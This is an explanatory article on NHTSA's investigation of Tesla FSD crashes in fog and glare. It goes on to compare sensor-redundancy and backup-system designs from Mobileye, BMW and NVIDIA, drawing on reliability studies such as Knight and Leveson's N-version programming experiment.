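On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its first review to an Engineering Analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The estimate counts cars equipped with FSD, not cars known to have a fault. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months, then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

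By then the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed "additional crashes" in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It is unclear from the wording how many of the nine crashes this finding covers.

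The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed. NHTSA has concerns about the software both before and after the update. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

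The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that involved FSD, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers were due on August 12, but the agency extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The case appears to be still open, since an AI-generated Chinese article treated it as current on December 5, 2026 (试驾备忘录, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, 2026).

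### How cameras can detect their own blindness

Tesla introduced a degradation detection system when it began to remove radar. Such a system estimates whether the camera images are still good enough to drive by. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the car alerts the driver, who has to look up, work out what is wrong and act. All of this has to happen before the car reaches whatever the cameras have missed.

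Detecting that the cameras are impaired is difficult because the evidence has to come from those same cameras. An image of thick fog with a lorry hidden in it can look almost the same as one of thick fog on an empty road. The software can't detect the hidden lorry, so it has to detect the fog before the fog is thick enough to hide anything important.

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more minutes of poor visibility but also produces more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 10 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches nine of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others produces about 100 false alarms. Drivers will soon learn to ignore it. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to ten but catch only five of the dangerous minutes.

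NHTSA has asked Tesla for the corresponding counts for two detectors, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and whether its efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility led the system to miss more real cases. The agency also asked about Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime annoys drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen can miss it. Tesla's reasons for the change are not public.

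The investigation excludes conditions that the car can correct for, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove, darkness that the headlights overcome, and glare that the camera can offset by adjusting its exposure.

### A late warning at highway speed

A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance $d$ to stop, where $t$ is the time before the driver brakes and $a$ is the deceleration:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

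At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 75 m before touching the brake. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 m. The driver therefore needs 150 m, or a warning five seconds before the car would reach a stopped lorry. With less time than that, braking alone won't prevent the crash:

| Warning before reaching the lorry | Distance left | Speed at impact |
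|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 108 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 97 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 68 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | The car just stops |

NHTSA's public documents don't give the warning time in seconds for any of the nine crashes, and the agency has asked Tesla for it. If "immediately before" means a second or two, the warning came too late for braking to help.

A camera-only car can also cope with a shorter view of the road if it slows down early enough. Suppose fog hides the lorry until it is 60 m away. By the same formula, a computer that starts braking half a second after detecting the lorry can stop in time from 86 km/h, while a driver who needs 2.5 seconds can do so only from 57 km/h.

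### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that conflicting sensor data create ambiguity, and that this is riskier than relying on one type of sensor. For example, radar might pick up a strong echo from a metal sign above a motorway while the camera shows a clear road. If the software follows the radar, the car brakes hard for no reason with traffic behind it, but if it always follows the camera, the radar has no effect on how the car drives.

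试驾备忘录 adds that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then dropped it because it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose that on a clear day the camera measures the sideways position of the car ahead with a typical error of 10 cm, and radar with an error of 50 cm. Averaging the two equally gives an error of about 25 cm, much worse than the camera alone. The best possible weighting gives an error of 9.8 cm, so even perfect fusion barely improves this measurement.

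The TransFuser experiments showed that an extra sensor can help or harm depending on how the network combines the data. Sensor weights that suit a clear day are wrong in fog, when the camera's error may grow to several metres while the radar's hardly changes. Disagreement between the sensors is useful then, because a grey image together with a radar echo from a vehicle ahead is a good reason to slow down.

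Tesla's data are a stronger argument. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the company has delivered 9.2 million cars in total and has 1.28 million active FSD subscriptions. The company has claimed that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. At that rate, an event that occurs once in 10 million miles would happen to the fleet about 20 times a day. Even if Tesla keeps a tiny fraction of its fleet's recordings, it can choose from far more fog and low sun than any study described so far had. A network trained on those recordings could learn to use faint cues, such as the glow of tail lights. The Passat's retrained network suggests how much this kind of training can achieve with a single camera.

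However, a person or a program has to pick out the useful recordings. Tesla's difficulty identifying its own FSD crashes suggests that a large fleet does not automatically produce well-labelled data.

### Counting photons

In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated its cameras' degradation in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description of it. Judging by the name, the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image.

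Using raw sensor data instead of processed images could help a lot in glare. Suppose a sensor can register up to 4,000 units of light per pixel, and the usual processing turns everything above 3,000 pure white. A road surface at 3,300 and a lane line at 3,600 both come out white in the processed image, but their raw values still differ. If sunlight raises both above 4,000, the sensor records 4,000 for each, and the raw data no longer distinguish the line from the road.

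Tesla's claim concerned glare, but raw measurements might also help in fog, which reduces contrast by scattering light. By a common definition, visibility is the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast. If visibility is 100 m, a lorry 200 m away keeps 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies randomly by about 1%, which is enough to hide the lorry. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the variation to 0.1%, so in perfectly even fog a camera could in principle detect the lorry twice as far away as a person could. Real fog is patchy and scatters headlight beams, so the practical gain is probably smaller.

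NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, a list of the software versions that use photon counting, and an assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash. Tesla got more time to answer these and other requests.

### Slowing down in bad weather

The newest version of the software, FSD v15, began to reach customers on November 21, 2026. *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (纯电星球News, 2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes in Chinese. The notes list more natural speed control in bad weather and better detection of debris and standing water.

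This is a sensible thing to improve, because a lower speed shortens both the reaction distance and the braking distance. But "more natural" doesn't necessarily mean slower, and a car that used to slow down too much in rain might now drive faster. The car also still depends on the same cameras to recognise poor visibility before it can slow down. The wider release is planned for December, so there has been little time to collect evidence from the road.

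### The missing radar and "Radar Saves Us"

Radar works in fog and glare, so it might have helped with the lead vehicles that FSD lost or never detected. It might not have helped every time, because its coarse resolution makes it hard to tell a stopped car from a bridge or a sign, and a pedestrian returns a much weaker echo than a lorry. NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

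Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar against its engineers' advice. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) repeats earlier reports that the engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It also cites a private message in which Musk accepted that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but insisted that no available radar was good enough. These accounts are second-hand. If they are right, Musk and the critics disagreed less about whether radar could help in principle than about whether the radars on sale in 2021 were good enough. Radars have improved since then.

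During the first phase of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone, and has requested the related messages, test records and safety assessments. The contents are not public, and it is unclear from the title whether the document describes a test, a proposal or something else. The title alone is not enough to establish 快科技's inference that Tesla may have known early on that removing radar was risky.

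### What is public about FSD's training

Tesla describes FSD v15 as an upgrade to every part of its "end-to-end driving network". Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that the network has a new vision encoder, the part that turns camera images into a representation of the road. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its robotaxis and humanoid robot. According to the release notes, the system also uses the fleet's preferred routes to learn how to navigate the start and end of a trip.

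Neither the release notes nor NHTSA's documents specify how much of FSD's driving comes from behaviour cloning and how much from reinforcement learning or simulation. In its letter, NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train its two failsafe detectors, but it did not ask the same about the driving network.

The nine crashes also involved older software. Tesla released v12, its first end-to-end version of FSD, to customers in early 2024, after the fatal crash. NHTSA is still asking which version each car was running.

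The case is therefore weak evidence about behaviour cloning. If glare or fog had erased the vehicle ahead from the image, a modular system with the same cameras would have missed it too. If the vehicle was still faintly visible, better training might have been enough to detect it. The videos that NHTSA has requested could help determine which happened in individual crashes. For now, the documents mainly show the danger of depending on one type of sensor, with a warning system that depends on it too.

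### Why there is no crash rate

Nine crashes in fog and glare could be an alarming rate or a better one than human drivers manage, depending on whether FSD drove a million miles in those conditions or a billion. Nobody has published that mileage, or a comparable figure for people driving on similar roads in similar weather. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode from July 2024 onward, but not for a breakdown by visibility, and the fatal crash happened before then.

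Tesla's published comparisons don't fill the gap. In one quarter, according to Tesla figures quoted by Collision Repair Mag, there was one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, a simpler driver-assistance system, and one every 993,000 miles without it. Such a difference can arise even if Autopilot doesn't improve safety. Suppose that, with or without Autopilot, cars crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles in town. If drivers use Autopilot only on motorways, and split their other miles evenly between motorways and town, it will appear 4.5 times as safe as driving without it.

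Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey told NHTSA in a June 2026 letter that Tesla appeared to have used misleading and incomplete statistics to promote FSD (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in v15's rate of critical interventions (how often a human has to step in), but it has not published the rate. Electrek estimates about 50,000 miles between such interventions, which would imply about 2,000 before the upgrade. This measure could also miss the failures that NHTSA is investigating, because a driver who doesn't know that the cameras can't see has no reason to intervene.

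### The driver as fallback

When FSD fails, the driver is supposed to take over. Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. But based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves.

A driver can't always tell from looking at the road whether a camera's view is impaired. Low sun can shine straight into a camera while a visor shades the driver's eyes. Electrek describes condensation that forms inside the camera housing, where a driver won't notice it without checking the camera feeds. An attentive driver may still brake in time for a lorry ahead, because it is visible through the windscreen, but a driver who has learned to trust the system needs an alert that the camera's view is impaired.

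Tesla and Musk have given drivers reasons to trust FSD. NHTSA lists 15 of their public claims and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla claimed in one post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether it was now possible to text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, raised a similar problem in a 2025 email to Tesla. She was concerned about a feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers, who are least able to supervise it. She also mentioned Tesla's plans for fewer "nags", the prompts that tell drivers to pay attention. Fewer prompts make the system more pleasant to use, but drivers may also react more slowly when they need to take over.

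Fog adds a common-cause failure, because it blocks the driver's view as well as the cameras'. Even an alert driver who takes over at 108 km/h with 60 m of visibility can't stop for a lorry that first appears at that distance. NVIDIA and Waymo build automated fallbacks that don't wait for a person to react. Mobileye keeps its camera system separate from a second system that uses radar and lidar, to make it less likely that both miss the same hazard.

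## Mobileye's two perception systems and the independence assumption

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, wants to build self-driving cars with two perception systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each must detect everything relevant on the road and build its own model of the scene. If low sun hides a stopped lorry from the cameras, the lorry should still appear in the radar-lidar model. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, named after the company's trademark for the design, contrasts this with fusing data from all the sensors into a single model.

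Mobileye also argues that its design is much easier to test, because proving that two systems are each fairly reliable takes far less driving than proving that one is extremely reliable. The argument works only if the two systems rarely fail together.

### What Mobileye has built

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of development cars, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras. In the finished car, the camera system is the "backbone" and the radar-lidar system is the backup. The camera system has some redundancy of its own because it detects vehicles both by their appearance in a single image and by triangulation between several cameras, although mud on the lenses could make both methods fail.

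In April 2022, Mobileye announced that it had cars with both systems driving in Israel (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *Mobileye AVs integrate True Redundancy sensor suite for hands-free operation in Israel*, 2022). It had begun seeking permission to remove the safety drivers, and the electronics site iconnect007 reported that it planned to launch a robotaxi service in Germany and Israel later that year. More than two years later, Mobileye's chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, still placed commercial self-driving "on the near horizon" in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024). The camera technology reached the market sooner, in a hands-free driver-assistance product called SuperVision.

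Mobileye has also developed its own imaging radar that captures finer detail than ordinary car radar. According to aeemobility's *Mobileye*, the radar makes half a million detections a second and can pick out a stationary vehicle under a bridge.

According to Mobileye, the two perception systems still share one mapping system and one set of driving rules. The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), use formulas to calculate safe distances and when to brake. The car applies RSS separately to each system's model of the scene, but if the rules assume that a lorry ahead brakes less sharply than it can, both calculated distances will be too short.

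Traffic lights are another weak point, because only the camera system can detect their colour. Mobileye does not explain how its camera-free cars deal with this.

### The hours needed to prove a failure rate

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Proving directly that a system causes only one death per billion hours would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. Changing even one line of the software would create a new system and restart the count.

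The size of these numbers follows from a short calculation. If failures happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of driving $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a car with rate $\lambda$ would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

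Showing that failures occur less than once per 100 million hours therefore requires about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, roughly as many as a million American drivers drive in a year.

Now suppose the car has two perception systems and is in danger only if both fail. Showing that each fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours per system. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is

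$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$$

or one in 100 million, with a ten-thousandth of the driving. Mobileye's own figures are similar: tens of thousands of hours for its design, against hundreds of millions for a fused system. The calculation is even cautious in one respect, because it counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous when they may be half an hour apart.

The 2017 version of the argument used three systems and a majority vote. It also allowed for some dependence, through a factor $c$:

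$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c\,P(\text{first fails})\,P(\text{second fails})$$

If each system has a probability of at most $p$ of missing a hazard, and at most $p$ of detecting one that isn't there, the vote is wrong with probability at most $6cp^2$. If the failures are independent, $c$ is 1, and with $p$ at one in 100,000 the bound is 0.6 in a billion, which is within the target.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that $c$ should be small because the sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather impairs cameras but hardly affects radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. They accept that fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to detect false ones. Their fog argument is only partly convincing, since lidar can also miss objects in fog.

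Mobileye also proposes to test perception on recordings of human driving, arguing that the car's own actions hardly change what its sensors encounter. That seems reasonable for detecting a lorry when the car is 30 cm off centre. But if the car has skidded and is pointing at the verge, both systems receive unfamiliar data at once, so a shift caused by the car's own actions can be a common cause of failure.

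### What a 5% common cause does

Suppose that each system still fails once in 10,000 hours, but that 5% of those are common-cause failures, which disable the other system too. If $\beta$ is this share, the joint failure rate is approximately

$$\beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2 = 5\times10^{-6} + 0.9\times10^{-8}$$

The car would lose both systems about once in 200,000 hours, 500 times as often as the once in 100 million hours expected if failures were independent. Nearly all of this joint rate comes from the first term, which is proportional to $p$ rather than $p^2$. Making each system ten times as reliable would therefore reduce the joint rate only about tenfold, unless engineers also removed some of the common causes.

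Shared driving conditions can make the two systems' failures dependent even when no single fault disables both. Suppose 1% of driving hours are foggy, and half of each system's failures happen in those hours. Even if the failures are independent of each other within the fog, both systems will fail in the same hour about once in 4 million hours, which is 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. Joint failures in clear weather would account for only about one in 400 million hours. Keeping the car off the road in fog would therefore reduce the joint failure rate by a much larger factor than it would reduce either system's own rate.

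Objects can also be common causes of failure. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind a BMW self-driving system, gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar software can both fail to separate from the background. Mobileye's design puts radar and lidar in the same system, so each may be a weaker check on the other than it appears.

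In 2021, security researchers designed a physical object that could escape detection by camera and lidar at the same time. Because they designed it to do this, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary objects would. But it shows that two different kinds of sensor can share a blind spot.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had tested a similar assumption about software in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The idea comes from duplicated hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that hardware parts that wear out tend to fail independently, but design mistakes may not.

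For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs from one specification, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

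The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together less than once in the whole experiment, but they did so 704 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

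The dependence also varied widely from pair to pair, which matters for a car with just two systems. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one, so $c$ was above 1,000 for this pair. Another pair failed together 15 times, when the expected number was 11. Many pairs never failed together. Different authorship was therefore a poor guide to how often two particular programs would fail together.

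Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately go wrong in the same places. Two perception systems could similarly both fail on a lorry lying on its side if neither was trained on enough examples.

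### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected, along with several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the programs had too little testing and that the task was too small to allow much variety. In their own study of six programs in six languages, identical faults were rare.

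About four years after the original paper, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles study had not tested independence. It counted identical faults, but two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They also argued that the study's 64-page specification, which prescribed many of the algorithms, left less room for variety than their own short one.

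Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a replication by a group that was led by NASA's David Eckhardt and included one of their critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. All of these experiments relied on students, so professional programmers might have produced different results. But Knight and Leveson saw no reason to expect fewer shared failures from professionals, and one of their participants with over ten years of experience had made mistakes that coincided with a beginner's.

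The reply also shows that redundancy reduced failures. A single program in the original experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. Groups of three with a majority vote failed on 0.004%, a rate about 17 times lower than a single program's. If failures had been independent, it would have been more than 600 times lower. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the failure rate 30-fold.

The question is topical again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. That removes the old objection about cost, but versions written by the same model may well contain the same mistakes.

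Unlike the 27 programs, which all received identical inputs, Mobileye's two systems measure different things. The lidar may easily detect a sunlit lorry that the cameras cannot see, so the systems' joint failure rate could be much closer to the rate expected if they failed independently. But Mobileye's descriptions of True Redundancy do not include a measured joint rate, and the experiment gives good reason to ask for one.

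### When the two systems disagree

Suppose the radar-lidar system detects a lorry ahead and the camera system detects an empty road. With three systems, the car could follow the majority, but with two it needs another rule. The table shows what different rules do if each system misses a hazard once in 10,000 hours, falsely detects one equally often, and fails independently of the others:

| When the car brakes | Missed hazards | False braking |
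|---|---|---|
| Its only system detects a hazard | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Either of two systems does | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 5,000 hours |
| Both of two systems do | 1 in 5,000 hours | 1 in 100 million hours |
| At least two of three do | 1 in 33 million hours | 1 in 33 million hours |

If either system can trigger braking, missed hazards almost disappear but false braking doubles. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would then brake unnecessarily about twice a day in total. Requiring both systems to agree almost eliminates false braking, but the car misses hazards twice as often as it would with one system.

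Mobileye does not state how it combines the two systems' detections in its descriptions of True Redundancy. It does state that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of each system's probability of missing it. This formula is correct only if a detection by either system is enough and the systems' misses are independent. A smartlab.news summary of a Forbes article reports that an obstacle counts as detected if either system identifies it. This report is second-hand, but it fits the formula.

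False braking is most dangerous at high speed with another car close behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that this is less of a problem in fog, because the affected system will treat high speed as unsafe, so the car will already be driving slowly. Passengers may still not want to use a car that crawls and stops whenever one of its systems is uncertain.

Giving one system priority avoids some false alarms but can discard useful information from the other. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a simulated crash in which comma.ai's openpilot had accurate radar data on the car ahead but ignored the car because its camera model's confidence was 49.9%, below the required 50%. In another simulated crash, the camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead, and openpilot matched that estimate to the radar measurement of a vehicle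 in the next lane.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several ways of adding a second model of the scene as a safety check. A check that relies on a single extra model is sensitive to false alarms. Combining that model's estimate of free space with the main system's makes false alarms less of a problem, but it creates a risk that engineers will develop the two models together, which could give them the same flaws.

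BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a majority vote. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. Werling and colleagues explain that software that fuses data from all the sensors does the normal driving, while three separate checks, one each for camera, lidar and radar, monitor whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two detect a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. A car can therefore use fusion for a smooth ride and still keep separate channels for emergencies.

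Mobileye's imaging radar might make a similar vote possible if it can detect enough without the lidar. But in the design Mobileye has described, radar and lidar together form one system.

### How much independence is enough, and how to measure it

A second system can be well worth having even if its failures aren't independent of the first's. In the 5% example, both systems failed together once in 200,000 hours, 20 times less often than a single system, which failed once in 10,000. Shashua also argues that if one system breaks down, the car can continue on the other, while a car with a single fused system would have to stop. This requires the car to detect the breakdown, but it doesn't require the two systems to be almost perfectly independent.

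Whether a 20-fold improvement is enough depends on the target. In 2024, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed that a self-driving system should fail no more often than human drivers do and should avoid unreasonable risks. The first condition is much easier to meet than the 2017 target of a thousandfold improvement.

The obvious way to measure dependence is to run both systems on the same drives, collect the hazards that the camera system missed, and count how many the radar-lidar system missed too. If the radar-lidar system detected all $n$ of them, the calculation used earlier for failure-free hours shows, with 95% confidence, that it misses less than about $3/n$ of the hazards that the camera system misses.

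To show that the radar-lidar system misses less than 5% of the hazards that the cameras miss, Mobileye would need about 60 camera failures. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 600,000 hours of driving. To justify multiplying the two failure rates, Mobileye would have to show that the radar-lidar system misses no more than one in 10,000 of those hazards. That takes 30,000 camera failures, or 300 million hours, which is the amount of driving the two-system argument was supposed to avoid.

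Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion about N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. At extremely low failure rates, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli did not find the other arguments for independence strong enough to assume it.

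The solution is to get more information from each hour of testing. Werling and colleagues start by assuming that errors are independent, as Mobileye does. In their example, three sensors miss zero, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians. Under that assumption, a two-of-three vote should fail about once in 90,000 encounters, and showing this by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters. They then drop the assumption and look for causes that might affect several sensors at once.

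They do this partly by staging situations on a test track, such as a stopped car that blocks part of the lane. They measure the distance at which each sensor detects the car, not only whether it does. Even tests without a failure then show whether fog or an unusual angle shortens the range of two sensors at once.

Varying several conditions at once also helps. In an illustration with made-up data, 96 tests covering all 16 combinations of four conditions revealed that the angle of the stopped car mattered, which 100 tests that changed one condition at a time missed. The combined tests revealed this because the effect of the angle depended partly on the approaching car's speed. Engineers can then build the measured effects into a simulation and weight each condition by how often it occurs on the road.

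This is a better basis for a safety claim than multiplying two rates, because other engineers can check each assumption separately. It can still miss a common cause that nobody thought to test, so Werling and colleagues also try to prevent common causes by training the three sensor channels on separate data sets and checking the shared training software for errors. Mobileye could do the same and publish how often its radar-lidar system detects what its cameras miss.

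### What ISO 26262 requires

ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for faults in electronics and software, assigns safety requirements a level from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A higher level requires more rigorous development. If two components provide redundancy, engineers may be able to split a requirement between them and develop each to a lower level, which the standard calls decomposition. For example, they could replace one ASIL D component with two ASIL B components.

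It has two main conditions. The components must be sufficiently independent, so engineers have to look for common causes of failure. Each component must also meet the original requirement by itself, as Werling and colleagues explain.

The second condition is difficult for perception systems to meet. Suppose the requirement is to avoid a stopped car that blocks part of the lane. A camera system that misses one such car in 10,000 does not fully meet the requirement alone, and neither does a radar-lidar system with the same miss rate. Werling and colleagues conclude that each of their three channels had to keep its original level, even though the vote protects the car from an error in any one of them. They consider this a limitation of the standard, which assumes that engineers can correct every error they find. No perception system detects every pedestrian in all conditions, however carefully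 engineers develop it.

Under this reading, Mobileye could not develop its two systems to a lower standard just because there are two of them. It could still count the second system's benefit when estimating crash risk, as BMW does, but that estimate would need a realistic figure for how often both systems fail together.

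## NVIDIA and Waymo: backup systems and safe stops

Mobileye's second perception system helps when the first one misses a lorry, but not when both detect the lorry and the planning software drives at it anyway. The learned policy TFv5 made this mistake in the Fail2Drive tests, where it detected a vehicle on a blocked road and still planned to continue at full speed.

A car can guard against such errors with a second program that rejects bad plans or takes over the driving. NVIDIA, which supplies software and computers to carmakers, runs a conventional driving system beside its learned one for this purpose. Waymo's robotaxis carry backup computers, brakes and steering. As a last resort, both companies' systems bring the car to a controlled stop, which can itself create dangers.

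### Two driving systems in one car

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that its two parallel systems provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

The first is an end-to-end model. Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, describes it in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) as pixels in, trajectory out. NVIDIA's newer models, called Alpamayo, also give reasons in words for their actions. They learn from human driving and from video that another NVIDIA model generates.

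NVIDIA calls the second system the classical stack. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes a modular pipeline of this kind. A perception module turns data from cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors into a model of the surroundings. A planning module then finds and scores possible trajectories, and a control module carries out the best one. The pipeline is "classical" because its parts are separate and testable, although it runs more than 20 neural networks.

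The two systems also run at different speeds. Wu puts the end-to-end model's delay at under 100 milliseconds and a classical stack's at several hundred. At 54 km/h, a car travels 1.5 m in 100 milliseconds and 4.5 m in 300. If a child steps out from behind a van, the model may therefore respond before the classical stack has detected the child. Checking a finished trajectory should take less time than planning a new one, but the check still needs up-to-date information about the scene.

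### A filter or a switch?

NVIDIA's executives have described the link between the two systems in different ways. Ralf Herrtwich, who directs automotive software at NVIDIA in Germany, told DVN (2026) that the classical stack acts as a filter. The learned model proposes trajectories that the classical stack would never have produced, and the classical stack judges whether each is safe to drive. Wu gives a similar account, in which the car makes a comparison at every frame.

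In a January 2026 speech, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that lets Alpamayo drive when confidence is high and otherwise returns control to the classical stack (Rev, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026).

These designs catch different errors. If the model assigns high confidence to a plan that would hit a parked car, a filter can reject the plan, but a switch that relies on the model's confidence may let it through. When confidence is low but the plan is harmless, the filter accepts the plan, while the switch hands over control. NVIDIA may use both, but its public documents don't describe how they would work together.

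With a filter, the car follows the learned model's path only if the classical stack approves it. The classical stack may falsely detect an obstacle and make the car brake unnecessarily, even if the learned model was right, or it may miss a lorry and approve a path straight through it. With Huang's switch, the evaluator decides which system drives, and Alpamayo doesn't need the classical stack's approval while confidence is high.

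Herrtwich assumes that the filter rejects perhaps 2% of what the model proposes, and expects this to fall to 0.2% after a few more versions. It is unclear what the percentage is measured against. If the model proposed ten trajectories a second, a 2% rejection rate would mean 12 rejections a minute, though many could come from the same few seconds of driving. A falling rejection rate could mean that the model is improving or that the filter has become less strict.

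NVIDIA has not published the thresholds, the rate of false rejections, the number of dangerous plans that get through, or what the car does immediately after a rejection. A June 2026 NVIDIA post describes "deterministic, rule-based functions" that stay within defined bounds, but gives no switching rule. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" without explaining how independent they are. NVIDIA's cheaper hardware version has ten cameras, three radars and no lidar, so both systems in such a car must depend largely on the same cameras.

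The CLA earned the best overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessment programme. The score covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, but not how often one of the car's driving systems corrects the other's mistakes.

### The simplex architecture

The general idea predates NVIDIA's software. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s, and Sha explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, although nobody can fully verify it. A simpler, verified controller stands by, and decision logic switches to it while the simpler controller can still keep the system safe.

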